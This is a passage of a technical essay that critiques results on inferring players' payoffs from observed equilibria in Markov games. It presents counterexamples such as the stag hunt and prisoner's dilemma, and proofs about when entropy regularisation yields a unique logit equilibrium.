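They also work through the stag hunt. When both hunters are seen hunting stag, a feasible payoff table only has to make stag at least as good as hare for a hunter whose partner hunts stag. One such table makes stag the better choice whatever the partner does, which removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. Another creates an equilibrium in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. Under the true payoffs of the repeated stag hunt, that pair of strategies has a Nash gap of $2/(1-\gamma)$.

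Before this proposition, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) had warned in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many games, including ones that are not trivially equivalent, fit any single equilibrium. They illustrate this with a two-player table in which both players are seen choosing the same action. Question marks stand for each player's payoffs against the action the opponent did not take, and the observed play is an equilibrium whatever numbers replace them. Freihaut and Ramponi credit them with this observation and add the size of the resulting Nash gap.

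### Whether the result depends on ties

The new equilibria in the four-state game depend on exact ties. At $(a_1,a_2)$, player 2 gets 11 and would also get 11 by switching. If the inferred payoffs had to make the observed actions strictly better than the alternatives, player 2 would switch to $a_1$ and the mismatched pair would no longer be an equilibrium. An earlier draft by Freihaut and Ramponi defines feasible payoffs with a strict inequality.

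Strictness does not remove the problem, because the inferred game can still have a harmful equilibrium in which the players randomise. Suppose that the inferred payoffs are zero except when the players match in $s_0$. Player 1 gets 0.1 for matching on $a_1$ and 0.9 for matching on $a_2$, while player 2 gets 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Both matching pairs are now strict equilibria. In a third equilibrium, player 1 chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.1 and player 2 chooses it with probability 0.9. Each player is indifferent between the two actions, because both give an expected payoff of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ in $s_0$.

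These policies mismatch 82% of the time. Their Nash gap in the true game is 8.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 73.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and more lopsided payoffs can bring it arbitrarily close to 12 and 102, respectively. This version is less worrying in practice because players who keep adapting tend to drift from such an equilibrium towards one of the matching pairs. The prisoner's dilemma, discussed below, yields a harmful equilibrium without ties or randomising.

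### Whether every inference algorithm fails

Proposition 3.4 covers any inference algorithm that returns feasible payoffs other than a constant. But its proof shows only that one choice of feasible payoffs leads to bad policies, and an algorithm could return different ones.

A safe choice is to reward each player for copying what they were observed to do:

$$\hat R_i(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = a_i^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

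A player who always copies their observed policy receives $1/(1-\gamma)$ from every state, which is the most these payoffs allow. A player who departs from it in some state gets less from that state, whatever the others do. Copying is therefore the only equilibrium, so training must return the observed policies, whose Nash gap in the true game is zero. The same argument holds in every Markov game with a deterministic observed equilibrium, so the proposition is false as worded. It would be correct to say that feasible payoffs can have equilibria with a true gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an algorithm that accepts any feasible payoffs is not guaranteed to avoid them.

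Fu and colleagues had already proved a positive result of this kind for one-shot games. Their method infers each player's payoffs separately and treats the other players' observed policies as part of the environment, so the inferred payoffs depend only on the player's own action. Suppose single-player inference and training reproduce the observed policy's payoff to within $\epsilon$ under every payoff function in the class considered. If the observed play of $N$ players has a Nash gap of $\delta$, the trained policies have a Nash gap of at most $2N\epsilon + \delta$ in the true game.

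The proof does not extend to Markov games, where one player's policy can change the states the others face. Fu and colleagues left that case open. Their method still did well in Keep-Away, where one player heads for a landmark while the other tries to push it off course. The trained policies had an estimated gap of 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random policies.

### Why copying is not enough

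Copying payoffs give no guidance once the environment changes, which is the situation that justified inferring payoffs in the first place. Suppose that two of the moves in the four-state game are exchanged, so that $(a_1,a_1)$ leads to the worthless state $s_2$ and a mismatch leads to $s_1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values become:

| True values after the change | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
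| $a_1$ | 3, 2 | 9, 9 |
| $a_2$ | 9, 9 | 11, 12 |

Each player should now choose $a_2$ whatever the other does, and an analyst with the true payoffs would see this immediately. The copying payoffs still give $(a_1,a_1)$, where Player 2 could gain 7 by switching to $a_2$, or 97 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

A change of opponent has the same effect. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each either swerves or goes straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. From one observed equilibrium, in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, the method infers that driver 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and that driver 2 gets 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, whatever the other driver does. Training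 on these payoffs reproduces the observed play exactly. But if driver 2 later meets somebody who always goes straight, the inferred payoffs still favour going straight, so the two crash and driver 2 gets −10 instead of the −1 for swerving.

Fu and colleagues measure the loss in a less artificial setting, a simulated auction with four bidders in which the winner pays their own bid. They infer the first bidder's payoffs from equilibrium bidding, then lower the item's value to the other three and let all four settle into a new equilibrium. The table gives the first bidder's average payoff.

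| First bidder's strategy | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under the true payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the original bidding | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Trained on payoffs inferred as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Trained on an inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any payoff function, but it did no better than copying against the new rivals; the difference between their scores was well within the variation across runs. The last method assumed the rules of the auction and inferred only how much the bidder valued the item. That value can be recovered from equilibrium bids and remains valid when the rivals change. This method did better because the form of the payoffs was known beforehand, which is rarely the case when analysing traffic or social behaviour.

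The claim about "any algorithm" can be made true for a changed environment. Suppose a game has one state and both players are always seen choosing $a_1$. Against $a_1$, player 1 gets 1 from $a_1$ and 0 from $a_2$. Against $a_2$, player 1's payoffs may be the same or reversed, and the observed play is an equilibrium either way. Now suppose a player who always chooses $a_2$ replaces player 2. If the trained policy chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, player 1 loses $1-p$ per step if the payoffs are the same and $p$ if they are reversed. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more. Therefore no algorithm, even with unlimited data on the original pair, can guarantee a Nash gap below $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, which is 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

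Bergerault and colleagues prove a related impossibility result without changing the opponent. A leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, usually but not always choosing well. They construct games in which no algorithm can keep the leader's loss below a certain constant with probability above one half if its data cover only one leader policy, no matter how many responses to that policy it has. The best commitment depends on how the follower would respond to other policies, and the data may contain no information about that.

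### Why the sample-size theorem still holds

Freihaut and Ramponi's Theorem C.12, a sample-size guarantee for a single observed equilibrium, seems at first to contradict the counterexample, in which the gap can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ even with perfect data.

The two results concern different policies. The criterion used in the theorem's proof is whether the policies recovered from the data have a small gap. In the four-state game, those policies are $(a_1,a_1)$, and their gap is zero. The criterion does not cover other policies that training on the inferred payoffs might return, such as $(a_1,a_2)$. The earlier draft states the criterion in the same way.

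In the main text of the published version, the criterion does cover every equilibrium of the inferred game. This does not conflict with the counterexample, because the criterion compares each inferred payoff function with the feasible payoff function that gives the smallest gap, not with the true one. When the data are perfect, the true and estimated feasible sets are identical, so each inferred payoff function can be paired with itself. All its equilibria then have a gap of zero, so the bad payoffs in the counterexample satisfy the criterion.

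### Which game needs the unique equilibrium

When payoff errors shrink to zero everywhere, the trained policies approach the true game's equilibrium if it is unique. Uniqueness does not guarantee this if the payoffs are fitted to one observed equilibrium. In a counterexample based on the prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their policies cannot depend on what happened earlier.

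| Joint action | True payoffs | Inferred payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each |
| One defects alone | 3 to the defector, 0 to the other | 1 to the defector, 0 to the other |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

In the true game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Suppose the analyst observes this equilibrium. Feasible payoffs must then make defecting against a defector at least as good as cooperating. The inferred payoffs meet this condition, since they give 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. They are wrong only about what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, which nobody in the data did.

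That one error turns the game into a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium of the inferred game, and since it gives both players a higher payoff, a training algorithm may well select it. In the true game, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 at every step, so the Nash gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Every preference in this example is strict.

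If both players follow the trained policies, each gets 2 per step, compared with 1 for the observed players. This gain isn't assured for someone who runs only one of the two policies, because a policy that always cooperates gets 0 per step against an opponent who defects, which is less than either player received in the data.

Uniqueness in the inferred game does solve the problem, however many equilibria the true game has and however wrong the inferred payoffs are. The inferred payoffs are feasible, so the observed play is an equilibrium of the inferred game. If it is the only one, training must return it. The observed play is also an equilibrium of the true game, so the Nash gap is zero.

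Freihaut and Ramponi suggest designing an algorithm that chooses payoffs to make the observed equilibrium the only one. They compare it to single-agent methods that choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. But copying payoffs already make the observed equilibrium unique whenever the observed players don't randomise, so an algorithm needs a further aim to be worth building. In an unchanged environment, uniqueness only returns the policies the analyst started with. In a new environment, the inferred game may again have several equilibria, and even a unique equilibrium can be wrong, as it was after the two moves were exchanged.

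### Observing every equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi's other proposal, Definition 3.5, is to infer payoffs from all equilibria of the true game. Payoffs then count as feasible only if they make every one of these an equilibrium. (The definition is printed with a strict inequality, which no payoffs can satisfy, because a player who "deviates" to their own policy gains exactly zero.)

In the four-state game, this works if the analyst knows all the equilibria. Knowing only the two matching pairs is not enough, because the lopsided payoffs described earlier make both pairs strict equilibria and still have the harmful third one. The analyst also needs the true game's randomised equilibrium. At $\gamma = 0.9$, player 2 chooses $a_1$ with probability 11/23 in that equilibrium, and player 1 is indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Player 1's inferred advantage from matching on $a_1$ must therefore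 be 12/11 times the advantage from matching on $a_2$, as it is in the true game. The same argument fixes player 2's ratio. The inferred game then has exactly the same equilibria as the true game, unless the inferred payoffs make a player wholly indifferent.

The proposal does not change which payoffs are feasible in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the analyst has already observed it. Payoffs that also make mutual cooperation an equilibrium therefore remain feasible. The definition ensures that the inferred game keeps every true equilibrium, but it allows the inferred game to have others.

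The proposal is also hard to carry out. Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games. Observing equilibria is hardly easier, because players who have settled on one do not reveal the others. Fu and colleagues suggest more modestly that a second or third equilibrium would help to distinguish candidate games. One way to obtain them is to regroup the players. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that three agents who play a two-player game in pairs can show up to three equilibria instead of one. Researchers can then rule out payoffs that explain an agent's behaviour with one partner but not with another.

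The number of distinct opponent policies required can be calculated. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study players whose choices include some randomness, so that every action has a positive probability. If a game has $M$ states and the opponents have $B$ joint actions between them, recovering a player's payoffs up to a constant requires observations against at least

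$$\left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

different opponent policies. For four states and two opponent actions, that is three. If nothing is known about the form of the payoffs, the analyst also needs data from two different sets of dynamics. With only one, a change in current payoffs can always be offset by a change in the value of later states, and no variety of opponents will reveal it.

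Even with enough policies, the estimate may not be useful if the policies are too similar. Opponents who enter a market with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three different policies, but the analyst learns almost nothing more from all three than from one. Liu and Lin prove that if the variation between opponents is ten times smaller, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data, and ten thousand times as much for payoffs that depend on two opponents jointly.

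An example with American Airlines and Southwest illustrates the problem, using 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so the data contain little information about how American behaves when Southwest is absent. Even the most precise estimate of how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much data.

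An analyst who controls one of the players can create the variation. Bergerault and colleagues have the leader choose policies that make the follower's responses as informative as possible. If the follower's payoffs are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the leader's loss after $K$ rounds is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms, and in the hardest games no method can shrink it faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the informative experiment is to cooperate and watch what the other player does. No record of equilibrium play would contain mutual cooperation, because it is not an equilibrium of that game.

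## Proofs about entropy regularisation: when only one equilibrium remains

Entropy regularisation is the usual way to give the inferred game a single equilibrium, so that training cannot arrive at different ones. Freihaut and Ramponi write that entropy-regularised Markov games "yield a unique equilibrium while preserving strategic incentives". In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium is indeed unique at every positive temperature, provided that the entropy bonuses keep the game zero-sum. In other games, uniqueness may require a temperature so high that the players choose almost at random.

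### Two-player zero-sum games

Let $A$ be the first player's payoff table in a one-round game, so that the second player's is $-A$. At least one logit equilibrium exists, because the logit formula is a continuous map from policies to policies and Brouwer's theorem gives every such map a fixed point. Taking logarithms of the formula gives, for all actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a) = (A\pi_2)_a - c_1, \qquad \lambda\log\pi_2(b) = -(A^\top\pi_1)_b - c_2$$

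where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ make the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that $(\pi_1',\pi_2')$ is another logit equilibrium. Subtract its equations from these, multiply each difference by the corresponding difference in probabilities, and add up over the actions. The constants drop out, because the differences in probabilities sum to zero. What remains is

$$\lambda J(\pi_1,\pi_1') = (\pi_1-\pi_1')^\top A\,(\pi_2-\pi_2'), \qquad \lambda J(\pi_2,\pi_2') = -(\pi_1-\pi_1')^\top A\,(\pi_2-\pi_2')$$

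with

$$J(p,p') = \sum_a \big(p(a)-p'(a)\big)\big(\log p(a)-\log p'(a)\big)$$

$J$ is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between $p$ and $p'$, one in each direction. Each term of $J$ is a product of two numbers with the same sign, so $J$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $p$ and $p'$ are identical. Adding the two equations cancels their right-hand sides, so both values of $J$ must be zero and the two equilibria are the same.

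The proof doesn't need equal temperatures, since each $J$ can have its own positive weight. The proof also holds however many Nash equilibria the original game has. For example, if every payoff is zero, all policies are Nash equilibria, but the only logit equilibrium is uniform play.

### More players and more rounds

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) extends the result to networks of players. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and uses the same policy in all of them. The players' payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight $w_i$, must add up to zero. Equilibrium selection matters in these games because a player's payoff can differ between Nash equilibria of the same game, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

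Let $r_i(\pi)$ list player $i$'s expected payoff from each action. The subtraction now gives

$$\sum_i w_i\lambda_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i') = \sum_i w_i(\pi_i-\pi_i')^\top\big(r_i(\pi)-r_i(\pi')\big)$$

and uniqueness follows if the right-hand side is zero. Leonardos and colleagues prove this with a lemma about its cross terms, but there is a quicker way to see it. Move in a straight line from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. All payoffs come from pairs of players, so the weighted total payoff is a quadratic function of the distance travelled, and the right-hand side is its quadratic coefficient. The total is zero all along the line, so every coefficient is zero.

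The same identity shows that smooth Q-learning, a standard learning rule, converges to the equilibrium. If all players have temperature $\lambda$, their weighted divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the time within which the divergence is guaranteed to shrink by a given factor.

A unique equilibrium is guaranteed only if every player has a positive temperature. If some players have temperature zero, the identity still fixes the policies of the players with positive temperature, but not those of the others. Leonardos and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of seven players who each want to match the next player and differ from the previous one. Without regularisation, the even-numbered players ended up with different policies in each of 100 runs. When only players 1 to 3 had a positive temperature, the policies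 of players 4 and 6 still varied. When all seven had one, every run ended with the same policies.

Markov games need a further step, because each round's payoffs include the value of the rounds that follow. With a fixed last round, we can work backwards: the last round has one logit equilibrium, its values complete the payoffs of the round before, and so on. With no last round, the two-player case follows from an argument of Lloyd Shapley's. Let $\mathrm{val}_\lambda$ be the first player's regularised payoff at the unique logit equilibrium of a one-round game. The value of each state must satisfy

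$$V(s) = \mathrm{val}_\lambda\Big[R_1(s,\cdot)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\cdot)\,V(s')\Big]$$

If no entry of a payoff table changes by more than $c$, then $\mathrm{val}_\lambda$ changes by at most $c$. Two candidate value functions that differ by at most $c$ therefore produce right-hand sides that differ by at most $\gamma c$, so only one function can solve the equation. Each state's one-round game then has a single logit equilibrium. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) prove uniqueness in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, assuming that play may start in any state. Without this assumption, policies in states that play never reaches could be anything.

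This argument requires the regularised game to remain zero-sum over time. Zeng and colleagues ensure this by subtracting each player's bonus from the other's payoff. If each player only receives their own bonus, as in the definition Freihaut and Ramponi use, both can gain from moving to a state with more room to randomise. This common interest can bring back multiple equilibria.

For networks of players, Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, works backwards from a last round and leaves the entropy bonuses out of later values. The way the next state depends on the players' actions must preserve the pairwise structure, as it does, for instance, when one randomly chosen player determines the next state. Without a last round, the Shapley argument fails because no single value function describes all the players' interests. Ma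 cites a proof by Park and colleagues that, in this case, even approximate equilibria with time-independent policies are hard to compute in general.

### How far a payoff error can move the equilibrium

The proof that small payoff errors are safe shows that if the true game has a unique Nash equilibrium, the trained policies approach that equilibrium as the errors shrink, but the proof doesn't guarantee a rate. The identity above gives a rate for logit equilibria.

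Let $\pi$ be the logit equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game and $\hat\pi$ a logit equilibrium of an inferred game with uniform payoff error $\varepsilon$. Repeating the subtraction leaves one extra term per player, which is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute changes in that player's probabilities. Write $d_i$ for this sum. The terms in $A$ cancel as before, so

$$\lambda\big(J(\pi_1,\hat\pi_1)+J(\pi_2,\hat\pi_2)\big)\le\varepsilon\,(d_1+d_2)$$

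Pinsker's inequality says that $J(\pi_i,\hat\pi_i)\ge d_i^2$. Since $d_1^2+d_2^2$ is at least $(d_1+d_2)^2/2$, it follows that

$$\tfrac12 d_1+\tfrac12 d_2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

Half of $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. With an error of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.1, these distances for the two players add up to at most 0.1. Only one of the two games has to be zero-sum. If both are zero-sum Markov games with the same dynamics, the values of joint actions differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound in each state becomes $\varepsilon/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$.

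The T/B game shows both the benefit and the drawback of regularisation. Without it, errors of 0.006 made player 1 switch from T to B, which reduced player 2's payoff from 1 to 0. At temperature 0.1, player 1 chooses T with probability 0.525 under the true payoffs and 0.495 under the inferred ones, so the error lowers player 2's payoff by only 0.03. But the regularisation itself has already lowered that payoff by 0.475. For player 1 to choose T 99% of the time under the true payoffs, the temperature would have to be about 0.002, and at that temperature the bound no longer rules anything out.

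A unique equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs is also useful for designing incentives. In *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) differentiate the regularised equilibrium with respect to the payoffs. A designer can then adjust incentives step by step towards a preferred outcome, instead of solving the game again for many trial settings.

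### Several equilibria at low temperature

Freihaut and Ramponi support their general claim by citing a theorem by Leonardos and colleagues that covers only networks of zero-sum games. A two-player game of pure coordination shows why the theorem does not extend to all games. Each player chooses one of two actions, and both get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't.

Let $x$ be the probability that the first player chooses the first action minus the probability that they choose the second, and let $y$ be the same difference for the second player. The first action is worth $y$ more than the second to the first player. The logit formula becomes $x=\tanh(y/2\lambda)$, and likewise $y=\tanh(x/2\lambda)$. Both functions are increasing, which forces $x=y$, so the equilibria are the solutions of

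$$x=\tanh\left(\frac{x}{2\lambda}\right)$$

One solution is always $x=0$, where both players choose at random. The curve on the right has slope $1/(2\lambda)$ at zero and flattens out on either side. If the slope is at most 1, the curve meets the line $x$ only at zero. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the slope is greater than 1 and there are two more solutions, one for each action the players might settle on.

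| Temperature | Logit equilibria | Probability of the action they settle on | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 97.9% | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 85.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 3 | 62.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

The last two columns describe the coordinated equilibria where they exist. Once the equilibrium is unique, the players no longer coordinate and each player's payoff has halved. The Nash gap doesn't measure this loss. It is zero when both players choose at random, because neither can do better against a partner who does the same, which makes random choice a Nash equilibrium of the matching game.

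The true game in the four-state counterexample is a matching game with larger stakes. Matching is worth 12 to one player and 11 to the other at $\gamma=0.9$, and mismatching is worth nothing. The actions available in the later states make no difference there, so the entropy bonuses are equal in all of them and cancel out. The threshold is half the average value of a match, or

$$\lambda=\frac54+\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

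which is 5.75 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 50.75 at $\gamma=0.99$. (The difference between the two matches lowers the exact figures by less than 0.003.) At a temperature of 5.75, player 1 chooses $a_1$ 51% of the time and player 2 chooses it 49% of the time. They mismatch in half of all games and get about 5.75 each, compared with 12 and 11 for the observed pair. Their Nash gap is only 0.12.

In practice, the analyst trains on the inferred game, which has its own threshold. This threshold is about 3.24 for the misleading payoffs in the counterexample at $\gamma=0.9$. Just above this temperature, both players choose $a_1$ 78% of the time, and their Nash gap in the true game is 1.5. Without regularisation, training on the same payoffs could return a pair of policies with a gap of 12. Regularisation therefore removes most of the gap here, but the players still earn only 7.9 and 7.3.

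In the stag hunt, the worse equilibrium survives. The game has three logit equilibria below a temperature of about 0.32. Above that threshold, the equilibrium near a joint stag hunt disappears. Just above it, each hunter goes for the hare more than 99% of the time in the remaining equilibrium. If an analyst watched two hunters take stags and then increased the regularisation until the equilibrium was unique, the analyst would train them to hunt hares.

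An earlier draft by Freihaut and Ramponi includes a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 each for stag, 1 each for hare and nothing for a mismatch. Its logit policies choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89, which satisfy the logit formula at temperatures 2 and 1, respectively, though the draft gives the first temperature as 0.5, its reciprocal. The equilibrium is unique at those temperatures, so the example doesn't show the problem. When both players have a temperature of 0.25, the same game has three logit equilibria, including one in which each hunter chooses hare 97% of the time.

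Payoffs that sum to zero across all players don't guarantee a unique equilibrium either. If the matching game gains a third player who has no choices and pays the other two their winnings, the three payoffs always sum to zero. But the first two players face the same decision as before, so they still have three logit equilibria at temperatures below 0.5. The theorem for networks doesn't apply because the third player's payoff depends jointly on the other two players' actions and can't be written as a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

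In some Markov games, no temperature is high enough. Consider one in which every payoff is zero. In the first state, two players each choose one of two actions. If they match, they move for ever to a state where each has two actions. If they don't, they move for ever to a state where each has only one. A player who collects their own entropy bonus can earn $\lambda\log 2$ per step in the first of these and nothing in the second, so matching is worth

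$$\frac{\gamma\lambda\log 2}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $6.2\lambda$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Uniqueness would require $\lambda$ to be at least half of that, or $3.1\lambda$, which is impossible. The game has three logit equilibria at every temperature, although it is zero-sum before the bonuses are added. Subtracting each player's bonus from the other's payoff, as Zeng and colleagues do, removes the problem. So does measuring the bonus relative to uniform play in each state, so that states with more actions offer no larger bonus. High temperatures then do work, because uniform play everywhere becomes nearly optimal for each player whatever the others do.

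### Conditions that guarantee uniqueness

For one-round games, a short calculation gives a temperature that is always sufficient. Suppose that each of $n$ players has payoffs within a range of width $D$, and that no player changes their policy by more than $t$ in total variation. The difference in expected payoff between any two actions of one player then changes by at most $2D(n-1)t$. The logit formula converts this into a change of at most $D(n-1)t/(2\lambda)$ in that player's policy. If

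$$\lambda>\frac{(n-1)D}{2}$$

each round of responses brings any two sets of policies closer together, so there can't be two equilibria. For the matching game, the condition gives exactly the true threshold of 0.5. For the four-state game at $\gamma=0.9$ it gives 6, slightly more than necessary. The required temperature rises with the number of players because each of them has more opponents whose changes can reinforce one another.

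*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for uniqueness that doesn't depend on the temperature. The logit equilibrium is unique if $C+C^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, where the matrix $C$ contains the costs that players impose on one another. In an ordinary game, a player's expected cost is linear in their own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of $C$ are zero and the condition holds only if the game between each pair of players is zero-sum. The paper presents the result as one for general-sum games, but it covers games that aren't pairwise zero-sum only if players also bear a cost that curves upwards in their own probabilities, such as a penalty for concentrating on one action.

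The subtraction argument extends their condition to other pairwise games. Let $\mu$ be the most negative eigenvalue of $C+C^\top$, and let $\Delta$ be the list of differences between two logit equilibria. Then

$$2\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\le\lambda\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i')=-\tfrac12\Delta^\top(C+C^\top)\Delta\le\tfrac{|\mu|}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

so the equilibrium is unique if $\lambda$ exceeds $|\mu|/4$. In the matching game, $\mu=-2$ and the condition again gives 0.5.

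Someone who sets the payoffs can impose a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium from the start. Yu and colleagues do this when they design tolls and subsidies that make two players avoid a collision. An analyst who infers payoffs does not have this freedom, because the condition may exclude the true payoffs.

Uniqueness also gives weaker protection against payoff errors in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum one. Suppose the inferred payoffs in the matching game are $1+\varepsilon$ for matching on the first action and $1-\varepsilon$ for matching on the second. Above the threshold, each player's probability of choosing the first action rises by about $\varepsilon/(4\lambda-2)$, which is $2.5\varepsilon$ at a temperature of 0.6 and $25\varepsilon$ at 0.51. The denominator depends on how far the temperature is above the threshold, whereas in zero-sum games it depends on the temperature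 itself.

Uniqueness is easier to obtain if one player moves first. In the leader–follower games of Bergerault and colleagues, the follower faces a single-player problem once the leader's policy is fixed, and the logit formula gives a unique response at every positive temperature, whatever the payoffs. The leader may have several best commitments, all with the same value to the leader.

Players who reason separately may not arrive at a logit equilibrium, even when it is unique. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2023) study what people would do if they knew how much individuals' tastes vary but had not agreed on an equilibrium. For each action, some people will choose it whatever they expect others to do, which sets a minimum share of people taking that action. These minimums narrow what everyone can expect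 of others, which raises the minimums again.

In one of their examples, health workers and the rest of the population decide whether to be vaccinated, and each group would prefer the other to do it. The game has two Nash equilibria in which one group is vaccinated and the other isn't. At a temperature of 2 it has one logit equilibrium, in which about 60% of health workers and 3% of other people are vaccinated, and repeated reasoning leads to exactly that equilibrium. In another example, a lopsided version of matching pennies at temperature 0.2, the logit equilibrium is also unique, but the minimums stay close to zero, so repeated reasoning leaves almost any behaviour possible.

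### The price of a high temperature

A logit equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. To bound its Nash gap, suppose that player $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ in a one-round game. The switch can't pay in the regularised game, so any gain in payoff must come with an equal or greater loss of bonus:

$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\le\lambda\big(H(\pi_i)-H(\pi_i')\big)\le\lambda\log|A_i|$$

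Here $H$ is the entropy of a policy, which lies between 0 and $\log|A_i|$. In a Markov game, the player can give up this much bonus at every step, so the Nash gap is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\log|A_i|}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound is loose for small sets of actions. With two actions in a single round, the largest possible gap is $0.28\lambda$, compared with a bound of $0.69\lambda$. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at temperature 0.5, each player cooperates in 12% of rounds and would gain 1 in each of those rounds by defecting. At $\gamma=0.9$, the Nash gap is 1.2 and the bound is 3.5.

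Zeng and colleagues prove similar bounds for zero-sum games, but their printed bound on how far regularisation moves the equilibrium value is missing the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. If every payoff is zero and the second player has only one action, regularisation raises the first player's equilibrium value from zero to $\lambda\log|A_1|/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the printed bound of $\lambda\log|A_1|$.

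Anyone who wants a small Nash gap can turn the bound into a maximum temperature. Wang and colleagues cite a result for two-player zero-sum Markov games: solving the regularised game to within $\alpha/2$ gives a Nash gap of at most $\alpha$ in the original game if

$$\lambda\le\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}{2\,(\log|A_1|+\log|A_2|)}$$

For a Nash gap of 0.1 with two actions each and $\gamma=0.9$, the temperature must be at most 0.0036. A zero-sum game still has a unique equilibrium at this temperature, as it does at any positive temperature. The four-state game's logit equilibrium becomes unique only at about 1,600 times that temperature. Its Nash gap happens to be small there, because random play is close to one of its Nash equilibria, but the players lose about half of their payoffs.

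### Cooling

Cooling is an attempt to get both a unique equilibrium and a low temperature. The algorithm starts at a high temperature, where the equilibrium is unique and easy to find, then repeatedly lowers the temperature slightly and finds the nearby equilibrium.

In two-player zero-sum games this works, and we can say where it leads. Let $\pi$ be the logit equilibrium at some temperature and $\pi^*$ any Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain in the regularised game by switching to their part of $\pi^*$. Adding these two conditions gives

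$$u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)-u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)+\lambda\big(H(\pi_1^*)+H(\pi_2^*)\big)\le\lambda\big(H(\pi_1)+H(\pi_2)\big)$$

The first term is at least the value of the game and the second is at most that value, so their difference isn't negative. The logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium. As the temperature falls to zero, its limit must be the Nash equilibrium with the most total entropy. That equilibrium is unique because the Nash equilibria of such a game form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave.

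Regularisation also speeds up the computation. Ordinary gradient methods can circle round the equilibrium of a zero-sum game without reaching it. Zeng and colleagues lower the temperature in stages and need at most on the order of $1/\alpha^3$ gradient steps for an error of $\alpha$. In *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) fix a small temperature in advance and need on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\alpha)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their guarantee does not require a unique Nash equilibrium, as earlier guarantees of this type for one-round games did. Ma obtains a similar $1/\alpha$ rate for networks of players in games with a fixed last round.

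For general-sum games, the theory goes back to Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who proved in 1995 that in almost all games a single path of logit equilibria, the principal branch, runs from uniform play at infinite temperature to one particular Nash equilibrium at zero temperature. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) recount this result in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. Following the path selects one equilibrium even if there are several at the final temperature.

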